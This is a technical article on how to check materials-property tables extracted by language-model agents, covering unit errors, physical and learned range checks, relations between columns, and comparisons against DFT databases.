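The clearest evidence of frequent unit errors comes from data extraction. Liu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to collect lattice constants from 2,267 papers. Of the 1,861 entries with a value, 327 (18%) were physically unreasonable: 310 were below 1 Å and 17 above 10 Å. The team inspected all seven source papers for the large values and a random ten of the 166 for the small ones. Most of the outliers from these papers were values in nanometres or picometres that the model had failed to convert, although the prompt specified ångströms. When the team had the model review two of the values, it still reported them as correct.

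Newer models did better on a separate set of 46 papers, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet making only two lattice-constant errors. But the team excluded entries with unreasonable values when building that set, so the results are weak evidence about whether newer models still skip conversions.

Manoj and colleagues audited 112 values that their GPT-4o pipeline had accepted from three papers. Four piezoelectric coefficients had the tenfold error and five stiffness values were 100 times too small, together making up 8% of the total. A typical modern paper would probably produce fewer errors, because these papers were old and dense with tables, and one was a scan. Some mistakes are already in the source. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model found a published surface area whose unit made it wrong by a factor of 10,000.

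Atta-Duncan gave five open-weight systems 1,000 word problems with the quantities converted to smaller units. Four answered 97–99.9% correctly. Mistral Small 4 got 69.9%, compared with 98% on the same problems before conversion. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. For example, when asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 cm each, it multiplied correctly but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Nearly all of these power-of-ten errors came from two of the four problem types, so their rate depends heavily on the type of problem.

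*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports an expert review of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on SciBench, a set of 580 university-level problems. Of these wrong answers, 35.7% were off by more than a factor of 100, which the reviewers attributed to units or exponents. Some may have been correct answers in a different unit. The paper's example is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ against 2.6, which would be the same length if the first were in metres and the second in ångströms.

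In other benchmarks, unit errors are a very small share of all errors. They made up 0.0% in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, and less than 2% in *CMPhysBench* (2025), which covers condensed matter physics. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) puts unit errors in a broader category that also includes choosing the wrong variable, and reports a rate of 14.5% for physics. A misplaced power of ten could count as a unit error in one study and an arithmetic error in another. Because the low figures are shares of all wrong answers, unit errors can also be fairly common in a benchmark but still make up a small share if there are many conceptual mistakes.

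Models often leave out the information a check would need. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers to scientific problems explicitly showed that they followed a required unit convention. GPT-5.1's answers showed this most often, 45.8% of the time, and GPT-4o's never did. An answer that fails this test can still be correct, but it leaves less for code to verify.

A builder also cannot rely on the agent to notice a wrong unit later. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. The models often rechecked their work after an arithmetic error, but unit errors frequently carried through to the answer. Larger models were more resistant.

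### The Guard in a heliophysics benchmark

Some agent systems give unit checking to a separate role. *Reasoning With a Star* (Lee, Spiewak and Walsh, 2025) presents one such system, SCHEMA, for heliophysics, the study of the Sun's influence on the solar system. An Architect first states the type of answer, any required unit and up to three acceptance checks. Up to three experts then work on the problem, a Synthesizer combines their answers, and a Guard reviews the result. The paper's benchmark has 158 questions from summer-school problem sets, 38 of them with numerical answers.

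The Guard is a model judge prompted to assess only the final answer line. A numerical answer must contain a readable number, with a unit if one is expected. If the question requires a particular unit, the symbol must match exactly. The default tolerance is 2% for physics and mathematics and 5% for other subjects. The Guard also considers whether the dimensions make sense.

The Guard returns a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, up to three problems and a short suggested fix. The system accepts the answer if the Guard approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7. Otherwise, the Synthesizer tries once to correct the answer, and the system returns the new version without a second review.

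These rules are better at enforcing format than at finding wrong numbers. The Guard can apply the 2% tolerance only if the Architect supplied a reference value. An answer of 3,630 metres would satisfy the unit rule because metres were requested.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, SCHEMA scored 44.3% and a single model call scored 35.4%. But a simpler chain of three agents with no checker scored 39.5%, and another design with its own evaluator scored 42.5%, about three questions behind SCHEMA. Lee, Spiewak and Walsh did not test SCHEMA without the Guard, so we don't know how much the Guard contributed. Code could apply the rules about numbers and unit symbols more reliably, and apply them again after the correction with almost no extra computation.

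## Checking ranges and relations within a table

A range check can catch many unit errors without reading any units, as it did with the alloy lattice constants that Liu and colleagues collected. But it would miss the Burgers vector that a model reported as a lattice constant. Comparing the two columns can catch that mistake, because the lattice constant of a face-centred cubic alloy is √2 times its Burgers vector. A row for such an alloy that lists 2.55 Å for both must be wrong.

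### Physical limits and learned ranges

Some limits follow from physics. A mass fraction lies between 0 and 1, and an absolute temperature is positive. Poisson's ratio, ν, measures how much a bar narrows when stretched. It lies between −1 and 0.5 for an isotropic material, one with the same stiffness in every direction. Outside those limits, some small deformation would release energy, so the material would deform on its own.

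Crystals have similar stability conditions. A cubic crystal has three elastic constants, which must satisfy

$$C_{11} - C_{12} > 0, \qquad C_{11} + 2C_{12} > 0, \qquad C_{44} > 0$$

Values of 120, 130 and 60 GPa for $C_{11}$, $C_{12}$ and $C_{44}$ each look ordinary, but $C_{11} - C_{12}$ is −10 GPa, so the crystal is unstable.

Code can reject a value that breaks a physical limit, provided the limit applies to the system. A stable cubic crystal must have $C_{11} > C_{12}$, but a correct DFT calculation finds $C_{11} < C_{12}$ for body-centred cubic titanium at absolute zero, because titanium takes that structure only when hot. The Shockley–Queisser limit of about 33% efficiency in ordinary sunlight applies only to solar cells with a single light-absorbing layer. Tandem cells, which have two or more, can exceed it.

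Other limits come from past data. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* describes a pipeline that extracts data on solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. To keep out tandem cells, the pipeline discards any cell with an efficiency above 27.5% or a voltage above 1.56 V. The theoretical efficiency limit for a single-layer cell is about 33%, so this filter could discard a valid result. Falling outside a range based on past data is a reason to recheck a value, but not to reject it.

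Learned ranges also go out of date. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, compared cells published up to 2016 with those from 2018 onward. Average efficiency rose from 10.5% to 13.6%, and half of the later cells had at least one material, composition or production method absent from the earlier ones.

Applying both physical and learned limits is useful. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model fitted to published cells to score new recipes. The two highest scores were 34.9% and 34.5%, efficiencies above the physical limit for a single-layer cell. The top scores from six conventional search methods were 26–30%, which is within that limit. But the same model produced those scores, and a learned limit of 27.5% would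 flag most of them for review.

### Setting a learned range and counting its false alarms

To set a range, start with trusted values for the same kind of material, obtained by the same method. The simplest range runs from the smallest value to the largest. If a new correct value comes from the same population as $n$ reference values, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. It therefore falls outside the range with probability

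$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 199 reference values, the probability that a correct value triggers an alarm is 1%, so a column of 1,000 correct values would produce about 10 false alarms. For eight independent columns, the chance that a correct row triggers at least one alarm is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 rows contain an error and the ranges catch half of them. A reviewer would receive 10 wrong rows and about 76 correct ones, so only about one flagged row in nine would contain an error. At five minutes a row, the review would take seven hours. Reducing the false alarms to about 10 rows would require about 1,600 reference values per column. The ranges would also be wider and catch fewer errors.

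The reference values need checking too, because one misplaced decimal point can widen the range tenfold. Dropping the highest and lowest values protects against this but doubles the false alarm rate.

Another common rule is to accept anything within three standard deviations of the mean. This works badly for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. Ghosh and Tewari (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Material Properties using LLM-based AI Agents*, used language models to collect 27,822 rows of data on thermoelectric materials, which convert heat into electricity. The mean electrical conductivity was 13,400 S/m, the median 370 and the standard deviation 28,100. The rule would put the lower limit at −70,900 S/m, too low to reject anything. Taking logarithms first avoids the problem.

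Narrow ranges catch more errors but suit fewer materials. Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, had a model extract data on how metals fracture under shock. Their prompt gave 0.5–0.6 as the typical ratio of shear to longitudinal sound speed in metals. For an isotropic material, that corresponds to a Poisson's ratio between 0.22 and 0.33. Gold (about 0.42) and beryllium (below 0.1) lie outside that range, so a check against it would flag correct data for either metal.

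### Relations between columns

For an isotropic material, the bulk modulus $K$ (resistance to uniform compression) follows from Young's modulus $E$ (resistance to stretching) and Poisson's ratio:

$$K = \frac{E}{3(1 - 2\nu)}$$

A steel with $E$ = 200 GPa and $\nu$ = 0.29 must have a bulk modulus of about 159 GPa. If a row with these values lists a bulk modulus of 120 GPa instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, although each is reasonable for a metal.

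The tolerance should depend on how the table's values are rounded. An error $\delta\nu$ in Poisson's ratio changes $K$ by a fraction of about $2\,\delta\nu/(1-2\nu)$. If the table gives $\nu$ to two decimals, the rounding error can reach 0.005, which shifts $K$ by 2.4% at $\nu$ = 0.29 and by 10% at $\nu$ = 0.45. A fixed tolerance of 2% would therefore raise false alarms, especially for soft metals such as lead.

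X-ray diffraction offers another relation. Planes of atoms a distance $d$ apart reflect X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ strongly at an angle $\theta$ given by Bragg's law, $\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$. Diffraction tables usually list $2\theta$, so the code has to halve the angle. For a copper X-ray source with a wavelength of 1.54184 Å and a peak at $2\theta$ = 34.6°,

$$d = \frac{1.54184}{2\sin 17.3^\circ} = \frac{1.54184}{0.5947} \approx 2.59\ \text{Å}$$

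Gallium nitride has an X-ray diffraction peak from planes spaced at half its 5.19 Å cell height, or about 2.6 Å. An agent that forgets to halve the measured angle $2\theta$ before applying Bragg's law gets 1.36 Å, which is also a believable spacing. Rounding the peak position to 0.1° shifts the calculated spacing $d$ by at most 0.004 Å, so a check that recalculates $d$ from the reported peak position can use a tight tolerance.

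A relation between columns is of little use as a check if the agent used it to calculate one of them. Rameshbabu and colleagues' model read a surface speed of 48 m/s from a graph, although the paper's table listed 54 m/s. It then used the wrong speed to calculate a stress of 0.41 GPa, instead of about 0.45 GPa. The wrong speed and stress agree with each other, so checking one against the other would not reveal the error. The table being checked should therefore record which values the agent calculated.

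### Five faults in six rows

The constructed table below lists density and elastic properties for six hard materials. One row is correct, and each of the others contains a deliberate error.

| Material | Density (g/cm³) | E (GPa) | ν | K (GPa) | Seeded fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al₂O₃ | 3.98 | 400 | 247 | 0.23 | ν and K swapped |
| MgO | 3.21 | 430 | 0.17 | 217 | Shifted row: all values belong to silicon carbide, the next line in the source |
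| Diamond | 3.51 | 1,143 | 0.07 | 443 | None |
| TiC | 4.93 | 440 | 0.19 | 443 | K duplicated from the row above |
| AlN | 6.15 | 320 | 0.24 | 205 | Density copied from gallium nitride |
| Y₂O₃ | 5.01 | 210 | 0.25 | 140 | Plausible invention: E, ν and K have no source |

The checks apply physical limits first, then learned ranges, then the relation for $K$ with a tolerance of 5%. The learned ranges are 2–16 g/cm³ for density, 100–700 GPa for $E$ and 50–450 GPa for $K$.

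| Material | Physical limits | Learned ranges | K from E and ν | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al₂O₃ | ν above 0.5 | Not run | Not run | Caught |
| MgO | Pass | Pass | 217, agrees | Missed |
| Diamond | Pass | E too high | 443, agrees | False alarm |
| TiC | Pass | Pass | 237, not 443 | Caught |
| AlN | Pass | Pass | 205, agrees | Missed |
| Y₂O₃ | Pass | Pass | 140, agrees | Missed |

The checks miss three of the five faults, all of them sizeable. The aluminium nitride density is nearly twice the correct 3.26 g/cm³, but no relation in the table includes density. The magnesium oxide row is consistent because all its numbers changed together. If the agent had instead swapped $E$ and $K$ for aluminium oxide, both values would have fallen within their ranges, but the relation would have revealed the swap because it gives a bulk modulus of 152 GPa instead of the listed 400 GPa.

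The invented row is harder to catch. If a model invented only the bulk modulus of titanium carbide, picking a number at random between 50 and 450 GPa, it would come within 5% of 237 GPa about 6% of the time. But a model that has learned the formula can invent three numbers that fit it. Catching such a row requires tracing each number to a tool's output. Either calculating density from the crystal's cell contents or comparing the values with a reference database would expose the other two surviving faults.

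Code could also flag the repeated 443, but repetition is often legitimate. Han and Zhou found that 62.3% of the solar cells in their cleaned data had the same full description as at least one other cell, usually because a laboratory had made several cells using the same recipe. The 60 cells in the largest group had efficiencies from 13.5% to 16.5%. Identical measurements for different materials are more suspicious than identical descriptions.

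### Missing values and false precision

Code that reads a blank cell as zero may accept the zero as a real value, and code that skips blanks lets an empty row pass every check. The safest approach is to return "unresolved", as Song and colleagues' verifier does when it cannot make a comparison.

The table should also record why a value is missing. Zheng and colleagues' pipeline blanks any field that fails validation three times, so a blank can mean that the paper gave no value or that the model never produced an acceptable one. Only 6,230 of their 15,642 model-extracted records stated the light intensity, and the team dropped its filter on that quantity. Assuming standard sunlight for the rest would have been risky, because in *An autonomous living database*, wrong information about illumination explained nearly all the model-extracted entries that failed the efficiency check.

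Removing incomplete rows can discard much of a dataset. In the solar-cell archive that Han and Zhou used, the band gap was missing from 24.9% of records. Their cleaning, which kept only records with all 19 core fields, reduced the archive from 42,443 records to 23,620. The remaining cells may not be typical, since some laboratories report more than others.

The opposite problem is false precision, where a value has more digits than its source supports. From $E$ = 440 GPa and $\nu$ = 0.19, a calculator gives a bulk modulus of 236.559 GPa. But a Poisson's ratio that rounds to 0.19 could be anywhere from 0.185 to 0.195, so the modulus could be anywhere from 233 to 240 GPa. The extra digits don't make the value wrong, and code can round them off. But if a later check sets its tolerance from the number of digits, it would reject a correct reference value of 238 GPa.

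### Order-of-magnitude estimates

Dimensionless numbers can expose large errors with very little calculation. For the steel slab, the Fourier number $\alpha t/L^2$ is the ratio of the elapsed time to the time heat needs to cross the slab. After 600 s it is 0.23, so the middle should be partway to its final temperature. Suppose an agent confuses minutes with seconds and lists 54.5 °C at 10 s instead of 10 min. The Fourier number is then 0.004, so the middle should still be at 20 °C. The slab's range check of 20–100 °C would miss this error because 54.5 °C is within the range.

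Thermoelectric tables have a similar test built in. The figure of merit is

$$ZT = \frac{S^2\sigma T}{\kappa}$$

where $S$ is the Seebeck coefficient (the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference), $\sigma$ the electrical conductivity, $T$ the absolute temperature and $\kappa$ the thermal conductivity. The product $S^2\sigma$ is called the power factor. $ZT$ has no units, and good materials have values around 1.

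Ghosh and Tewari report a median power factor of 2.0 W/(m·K²) and a median thermal conductivity of 1.07 W/(m·K). At 600 K, these give a $ZT$ of about 1,100, but the median in the table is 0.75. Medians from different rows need not fit the formula for $ZT$ exactly, but that can't plausibly explain a factor of 1,500. A wrong unit label is more likely, since 2.0 mW/(m·K²) would give a $ZT$ of 1.1. The electrical conductivities may also have a unit problem, because using their median with the median Seebeck coefficient gives a $ZT$ of 0.002. Ghosh and Tewari's accuracy test for numerical properties covered $ZT$, the Seebeck coefficient and thermal conductivity, so it could not have revealed a problem in the power factors or electrical conductivities.

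### How often extracted tables are wrong

A review by Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, puts the precision of the best language-model pipelines in the high 80s to mid 90s. Precision is the percentage of extracted values that are correct. The review concludes that people still need to verify the data.

Rameshbabu and colleagues measured a similar rate. Gemini 3 Pro filled a 37-column table from 30 papers, and 94.7% of 11,967 values were correct. Accuracy was 94.9% for values from text and tables, 92.0% for calculated values and 83.5% for values read from figures. A row of ten values would be entirely correct 58% of the time if errors were independent, and probably more often because errors cluster in practice. In one figure, the model misread an axis and reported strain rates ten times too small, which a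 check against a learned range might catch. In another, it assigned a strength to the wrong experiment because two markers overlapped, and that value would probably pass the check.

Accuracy also varies by column, even for the same model. *Material Database Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two published databases. For the yield strength of alloys, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.3 MPa, compared with 138 MPa for GPT-5.4. But for the depth of the molten pool in metal 3D printing, Opus scored 46% on a measure that combines precision with completeness, while the best model scored 75%. The alloy comparison left out rows where the model got the composition, source paper or hardness wrong.

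The models also returned between 418 and 629 rows for the alloy database, which has 366. Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute the extra rows to values the models interpolated from graphs. Interpolated values follow the plotted trend, so range checks will rarely catch them. Comparing the number of rows with the number of plotted points would be more effective.

Tables made by people are also an imperfect standard. When 13 experts labelled solar-cell papers for *An autonomous living database*, they fully agreed in only 13% of cases.

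### What the filters removed

In *From Text to Insight* (2024), Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues noted that chemical knowledge can be used to check extracted data for consistency, but that few projects had done so. One simple check is to count the atoms on both sides of a reaction.

The pipeline in *An autonomous living database* has such a check. A solar cell's efficiency must equal

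$$\text{PCE} = \frac{J_{sc} \times V_{oc} \times FF}{P_{in}}$$

where $J_{sc}$ is the current density at zero voltage, $V_{oc}$ the voltage at zero current, $FF$ the fill factor (the share of their product that the cell can deliver) and $P_{in}$ the incoming light power. The pipeline discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Among 40,640 entries compiled by people, 82.2% passed, compared with 99.6% of 4,279 entries extracted by a language model. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the pipeline had already applied the check to the model's entries.

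It also does not show that 17.8% of the human entries contain mistakes, because many list averages over several cells, and averages need not satisfy the formula. For example, in standard sunlight (100 mW/cm²), a cell with 20 mA/cm², 1.0 V and a fill factor of 0.70 has an efficiency of 14.0%, and one with 24 mA/cm², 1.1 V and a fill factor of 0.80 has an efficiency of 21.1%. The average efficiency is 17.6%, but applying the formula to the averaged inputs gives 17.3%, a difference just large enough to fail the check.

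Ryu, Son and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Quality Thermoelectric Material Database with Self-Consistent ZT Filtering*, show that checking a relation between properties can remove many more samples than looser filters. They started with 15,532 thermoelectric samples from Starrydata2, an open database of values digitised from published figures. An older set of filters, aimed at known types of error, left 15,053. Recalculating $ZT$ from the other reported properties and comparing it with the published curve left 10,840. Some of the discrepancies came from the papers themselves. In one case from the team's own database, a paper showed a peak $ZT$ of 1.5, but its measured properties gave 1.07. The paper had extended its curve to 898 K, although the measurements stopped at 852 K.

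The number of samples that passed depended strongly on the tolerance. In the team's own database of 355 samples, 272 passed at the default setting, which allows a difference of 0.1 in $ZT$. Halving all the tolerances left 187, and cutting them to a fifth left 71. The strictest setting probably removes many correct samples, because digitising a figure introduced errors of up to 1% in the team's test. The formula squares the Seebeck coefficient, so 1% errors in all three measured properties could shift a $ZT$ of 1 by 0.04, twice the strictest tolerance.

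## Comparing values with databases

A database lookup would have exposed the wrong aluminium nitride density that passed every check in the constructed table. Most lookups are harder, because a database may list several crystal forms of one compound, and a correctly computed band gap depends on the density functional used. The code first has to find an entry that describes the same thing as the agent's value, then compare the difference between the two with the usual variation among correct entries.

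### Finding a comparable entry

An entry is comparable if it matches the agent's result in compound, crystal form, quantity and method.

The compound is the easy part. Code reduces both formulas to the smallest whole numbers, so that Al₄O₆ matches Al₂O₃, and compares them.

A chemical formula doesn't specify how the atoms are arranged. When Lee and colleagues asked their agent for aluminium oxide, it found 14 crystal forms in JARVIS-DFT. The most stable one, corundum, had the highest bulk modulus (241 GPa) and the widest band gap (7.57 eV with the MBJ functional), so a correct value of either property for corundum would look too high next to any of the other 13. Comparing space groups, the standard labels for a crystal's symmetry, removes many wrong matches. Different structures can share a space group, so the code should also compare the positions of the atoms, but this isn't always possible.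 In *MatQuery*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a system that queries six databases in plain language, and in a pilot they could compare only 115 of 300 pairs of records by structure.

If the agent's result doesn't state the crystal form, a common fallback is to compare it with the most stable database entry for the formula. *Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI* (Jha, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) matched materials by structure as well as formula and found that formation energies in three databases differed from experiment by 0.076–0.084 eV/atom on average. Earlier studies that used the fallback reported differences of 0.078–0.172 eV/atom, but they covered different materials, so better matching may explain only part of the improvement. The fallback is riskier for band gaps because a crystal form's band gap has no fixed relation to its stability.

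Two values can have the same unit but measure different quantities, so a comparison needs more than matching units. Formation energy and energy above the hull are both in eV per atom, but the first compares a compound with its elements and the second with competing compounds. A stable compound always has an energy above the hull of zero, whatever its formation energy. Databases also use different names for the same quantity, such as `Egap` in AFLOW, `band_gap` in the Materials Project and `optb88vdw_bandgap` in JARVIS-DFT for the band gap. OPTIMADE, a shared interface to many databases, standardises requests, but each provider defines what its returned values mean. Zhang and Chen therefore built a catalogue that gives each field's meaning, unit and plausible range, and whether its calculation method needs to be stated.

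The method includes the functional and several settings. Siron, Djafar and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-Bulk*, merged the Materials Project, Alexandria and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). They treated two entries as compatible only if these choices matched:

- the functional
- the pseudopotentials, which are simplified stand-ins for an atom's inner electrons
- the U values, which correct for electrons that stay close to one atom
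- the treatment of electron spin

Among pairs of compatible entries with matching structures, 1% differed in energy by more than 0.25 eV/atom. Over 10% of pairs differed by that much when one entry was compatible and the other was not. The compatibility rule is probably stricter than necessary, because many incompatible entries also agreed closely.

In code, the comparison can look like this:

```python
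KEYS = ("formula", "crystal_form", "quantity", "unit", "method")

def compare(result, entry, tolerance):
    needed = KEYS + ("value",)
    if any(result[k] is None or entry[k] is None for k in needed):
        return "unresolved"
    if any(result[k] != entry[k] for k in KEYS):
        return "not comparable"
    if abs(result["value"] - entry["value"]) <= tolerance:
        return "agrees"
    return "differs"
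```

The last verdict is "differs" instead of "wrong" because the entry may be the one at fault.

### How much databases disagree

Hegde and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying uncertainty in high-throughput density functional theory*, compared AFLOW, the Materials Project (MP) and OQMD two at a time, using only calculations that started from the same crystal structure. For each pair of values $x$ and $y$, they divided the difference by the average:

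$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x+y|/2}\times 100\%$$

The percentages below are medians of this quantity. The last column gives the typical difference between the two databases whose values differed most in absolute terms.

| Property | AFLOW–MP | AFLOW–OQMD | MP–OQMD | Largest typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | 5.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.105 eV/atom |
| Volume | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.65 Å³/atom |
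| Band gap | 3.8% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 0.21 eV |
| Total magnetisation | 0.5% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 0.15 μB per formula unit |

μB is the Bohr magneton, roughly the magnetic moment of one electron. Up to 7% of records also differed between the databases on whether a material is a metal, and up to 15% on whether it is magnetic.

Most of the spread between databases comes from settings and from corrections applied after the calculation, and little comes from the choice of DFT code. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere et al., 2016) compared 15 codes on 71 elemental crystals and found that recent codes agreed with each other about as well as high-precision experiments do.

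Formation energies show how large a correction can be. The formation energy per atom is

$$E_f = E - \sum_i x_i\,\mu_i$$

where $E$ is the compound's total energy per atom, $x_i$ the fraction of element $i$ and $\mu_i$ that element's reference energy. Hegde and colleagues report a reference energy for oxygen of about −4.9 eV in the Materials Project and −4.5 eV in OQMD, because the two projects fitted it to different experimental data. Three in five atoms of aluminium oxide are oxygen. If nothing else differed, its formation energy would differ by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 eV/atom between the databases, even with identical total energies.

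Compounds made only of metals avoid the oxygen problem. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) reports that the Materials Project and AFLOW typically differ by 18 meV/atom on these compounds (1,000 meV is 1 eV), compared with 105 meV/atom across all chemistries. AFLOW differs from databases that publish uncorrected PBE energies by only 6–8 meV/atom. Adjusting the reference energy of each element removed little of the 18 meV/atom difference between the Materials Project and AFLOW, and the cause of that difference is unknown.

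Band gaps depend more on the settings. Hegde and colleagues found a median difference between AFLOW and the Materials Project of 2.3% for non-magnetic materials and 27.4% for magnetic ones, for which the databases often used different pseudopotentials or U values. In *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, Lu, Li and Reimers (2025) compared three sets of calculations on semiconductors and insulators. Even with the same functional, band gaps differed by 0.15–0.22 eV on average. Two HSE06 gaps for magnesium oxide differed by 3.89 eV. They identify the likely cause as one group's decision to save computer time by running HSE06 only at the k-points where PBE had placed the edges of the gap.

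### Setting the tolerance

The medians in the table would make poor tolerances because half of all correct values differ by more than the median. A tolerance has to come from the upper end of the distribution.

*Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (Song, Pang and Cheng, 2026) provides some of this information. It matches crystals across 55 databases and compares values calculated at similar levels of theory. The last column below is based on the assumption that all the entries are correct, so every disagreement would be a false alarm.

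| Property | Tolerance | Crystals whose values agree | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | 0.05 eV/atom | 65.3% | 35% |
| Energy above the hull | 0.05 eV/atom | 64.2% | 36% |
| Band gap | 0.05 eV | 82.1% | 18% |
| Bulk modulus | 5 GPa | 44.3% | 56% |

The band gaps agree surprisingly well given the differences Hegde and colleagues found. Metals may be part of the reason, since the values match exactly when both databases list a metal's gap as zero. A tolerance of 5 GPa is clearly too tight for a hard material such as corundum, where it is only 2% of the bulk modulus.

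Formation energies differed by more than 0.205 eV/atom for a tenth of crystals, so a tolerance of that size would raise false alarms for about 10% of crystals. This tolerance is loose, but it would still catch the error if an agent reported gallium nitride's formation energy as −1.142 eV per atom when that is the value per formula unit, because the two values differ by 0.571 eV/atom.

The same tolerance is too loose for deciding whether a compound is stable, because researchers usually set the cutoff at a few tens of meV per atom above the hull. An agent should calculate stability from energies in a single database, where the same reference energies and corrections apply to every compound. If a compound's energy comes from one database and its competitors' energies come from another, a stable compound can appear unstable, or an unstable one stable.

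A builder can get tighter tolerances by measuring the spread for the relevant kind of material. Take compounds of the same class that appear in both databases, match them with the rules above and list the differences. If the agent's correct values behave like the $n$ pairs in the list, a new one will exceed the largest difference with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 pairs, the false-alarm rate is 1%. Someone should inspect the extremes first, as with the reference values for a learned range. The size of the differences depends heavily on the class of material. For nitrides, the median difference in formation energy between the Materials Project and OQMD was 14.5%, more than twice the median for all materials. Using current data also helps, because Hegde and colleagues' figures describe the databases as of 2020.

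This spread does not apply to a value that the agent claims to have copied. If the table cites a particular JARVIS-DFT entry as the source, the number must match the value in that entry, apart from rounding.

### Agent, database and experiment

Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the same value: the one their agent reported, the one in JARVIS-DFT and the one measured by experiment. This comparison separates the agent's mistakes from errors already in the database. The table gives mean absolute errors.

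| Property | Materials | Agent vs database | Database vs experiment | Agent vs experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 54 | 0 eV | 0.5 eV | 0.5 eV |
| Bulk modulus | 21 | 0 GPa | 5.73 GPa | 5.73 GPa |
| Superconducting temperature | 13 | 3.56 K | 3.38 K | 5.77 K |

For band gaps and bulk moduli, all the error against experiment came from the database. (Copper oxide, Cu₂O, had no MBJ band gap for the agent to copy.)

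For superconducting temperatures, the errors of 3.56 K and 3.38 K sum to 6.94 K, but the total error is 5.77 K. The signed differences do add up for each material:

$$V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{exp}} = (V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{db}}) + (V_{\text{db}} - V_{\text{exp}})$$

The averages don't, because taking absolute values discards the signs, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Magnesium diboride, MgB₂, makes a good example. It becomes superconducting at about 39 K, but JARVIS-DFT lists 32.7 K. Here are three values an agent might report:

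| Agent reports | Agent − database | Database − experiment | Agent − experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.7 K | 0 | −6.3 K | −6.3 K |
| 39.0 K | +6.3 K | −6.3 K | 0 |
| 26.4 K | −6.3 K | −6.3 K | −12.6 K |

The mean absolute errors in the three columns are 4.2, 6.3 and 6.3 K. In general, the mean total error can be anything from the difference between the other two means to their sum. For Lee and colleagues' 13 superconductors, that range is 0.18–6.94 K.

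The agent's measured overall mean error of 5.77 K is near the top of the range and 2.39 K above the database's 3.38 K. If every value the agent substituted from memory had been closer to experiment, its mean error would have been below the database's. Some substitutions must therefore have increased the error by enough to outweigh the improvements.

A check against the database would correctly flag both kinds of change, because in each case the table gives the wrong source for the number. Restoring the database value or citing a measurement for the new one would fix this.

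Comparing calculated values with experiment requires a separate tolerance for each functional, because the mean band-gap error ranged from 0.27 eV for HSE06 to 1.42 eV for OptB88vdW. The type of material also matters, since the agent's mean error was about 1 eV for oxides and halides, 0.38 eV for nitrides and 0.17 eV for two-dimensional materials, though each group had fewer than ten materials. Standard functionals give band gaps 30–50% below experiment, so a calculated gap well above the measured one is more suspect than one equally far below it.

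### When agreement means little

Agreement with a reference value is evidence only if the two values could have differed. Databases often can't provide an independent check on each other because they share structures and methods. AFLOW, the Materials Project and OQMD all start largely from the same collection of experimental structures and use the same program, VASP, and mostly the same functional, PBE. If PBE is inaccurate for a material, all three databases are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

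Formation energies show the size of the shared error. The median difference between AFLOW and OQMD is 0.019 eV/atom. Jha and colleagues found a mean difference of 0.084 eV/atom between OQMD and experiment, more than four times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares a median with a mean and the two figures cover different materials. But it does show that close agreement between databases can't establish a formation energy to within 0.02 eV/atom.

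Some databases also contain each other's data. Alexandria took structures from the Materials Project and AFLOW, and according to Siron and colleagues, its records don't clearly identify each structure's source. JARVIS hosts a copy of Alexandria alongside its own calculations, and *The JARVIS Infrastructure is All You Need for Materials Design* warns of possible overlap between its databases. Song, Pang and Cheng found that some of the entries that agreed most closely came from a single calculation that two databases had imported. An agent that reports such a value as "confirmed by two databases" has only one calculation to support it. Code can catch some of these cases by comparing the entries' original identifiers, and a match to the last decimal place is a reason to suspect a copy.

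The most extreme case is a value checked against the tool that produced it. Lee and colleagues wanted to test their agent on materials that a language model could not have memorised, so they built two sets of crystals:

- DEF-57 has 57 crystals with defects. The team removed, replaced or swapped atoms in silicon, gallium nitride, magnesium oxide, aluminium oxide and sodium chloride.
- HYP-60 has 60 hypothetical compounds. The team took six known crystals and replaced all the atoms of one element with a chemically plausible substitute.

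No database had reference band gaps for the defective and hypothetical crystals, so the team calculated them with ALIGNN, a neural network that predicts properties from structure. The agent also used ALIGNN to answer the questions. The agent's mean error was 0.001 eV on the defective crystals and 0.003 eV on the hypothetical ones. Without tools, the language model's errors were 1.86 and 1.25 eV.

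The tiny errors show that the agent passed the right structure to ALIGNN and copied the output correctly, but not whether ALIGNN's band gaps are right. If ALIGNN were 1 eV too low for every defective crystal, the agent's measured error would still be 0.001 eV. The check therefore has a miss rate of 100% for ALIGNN's own errors.

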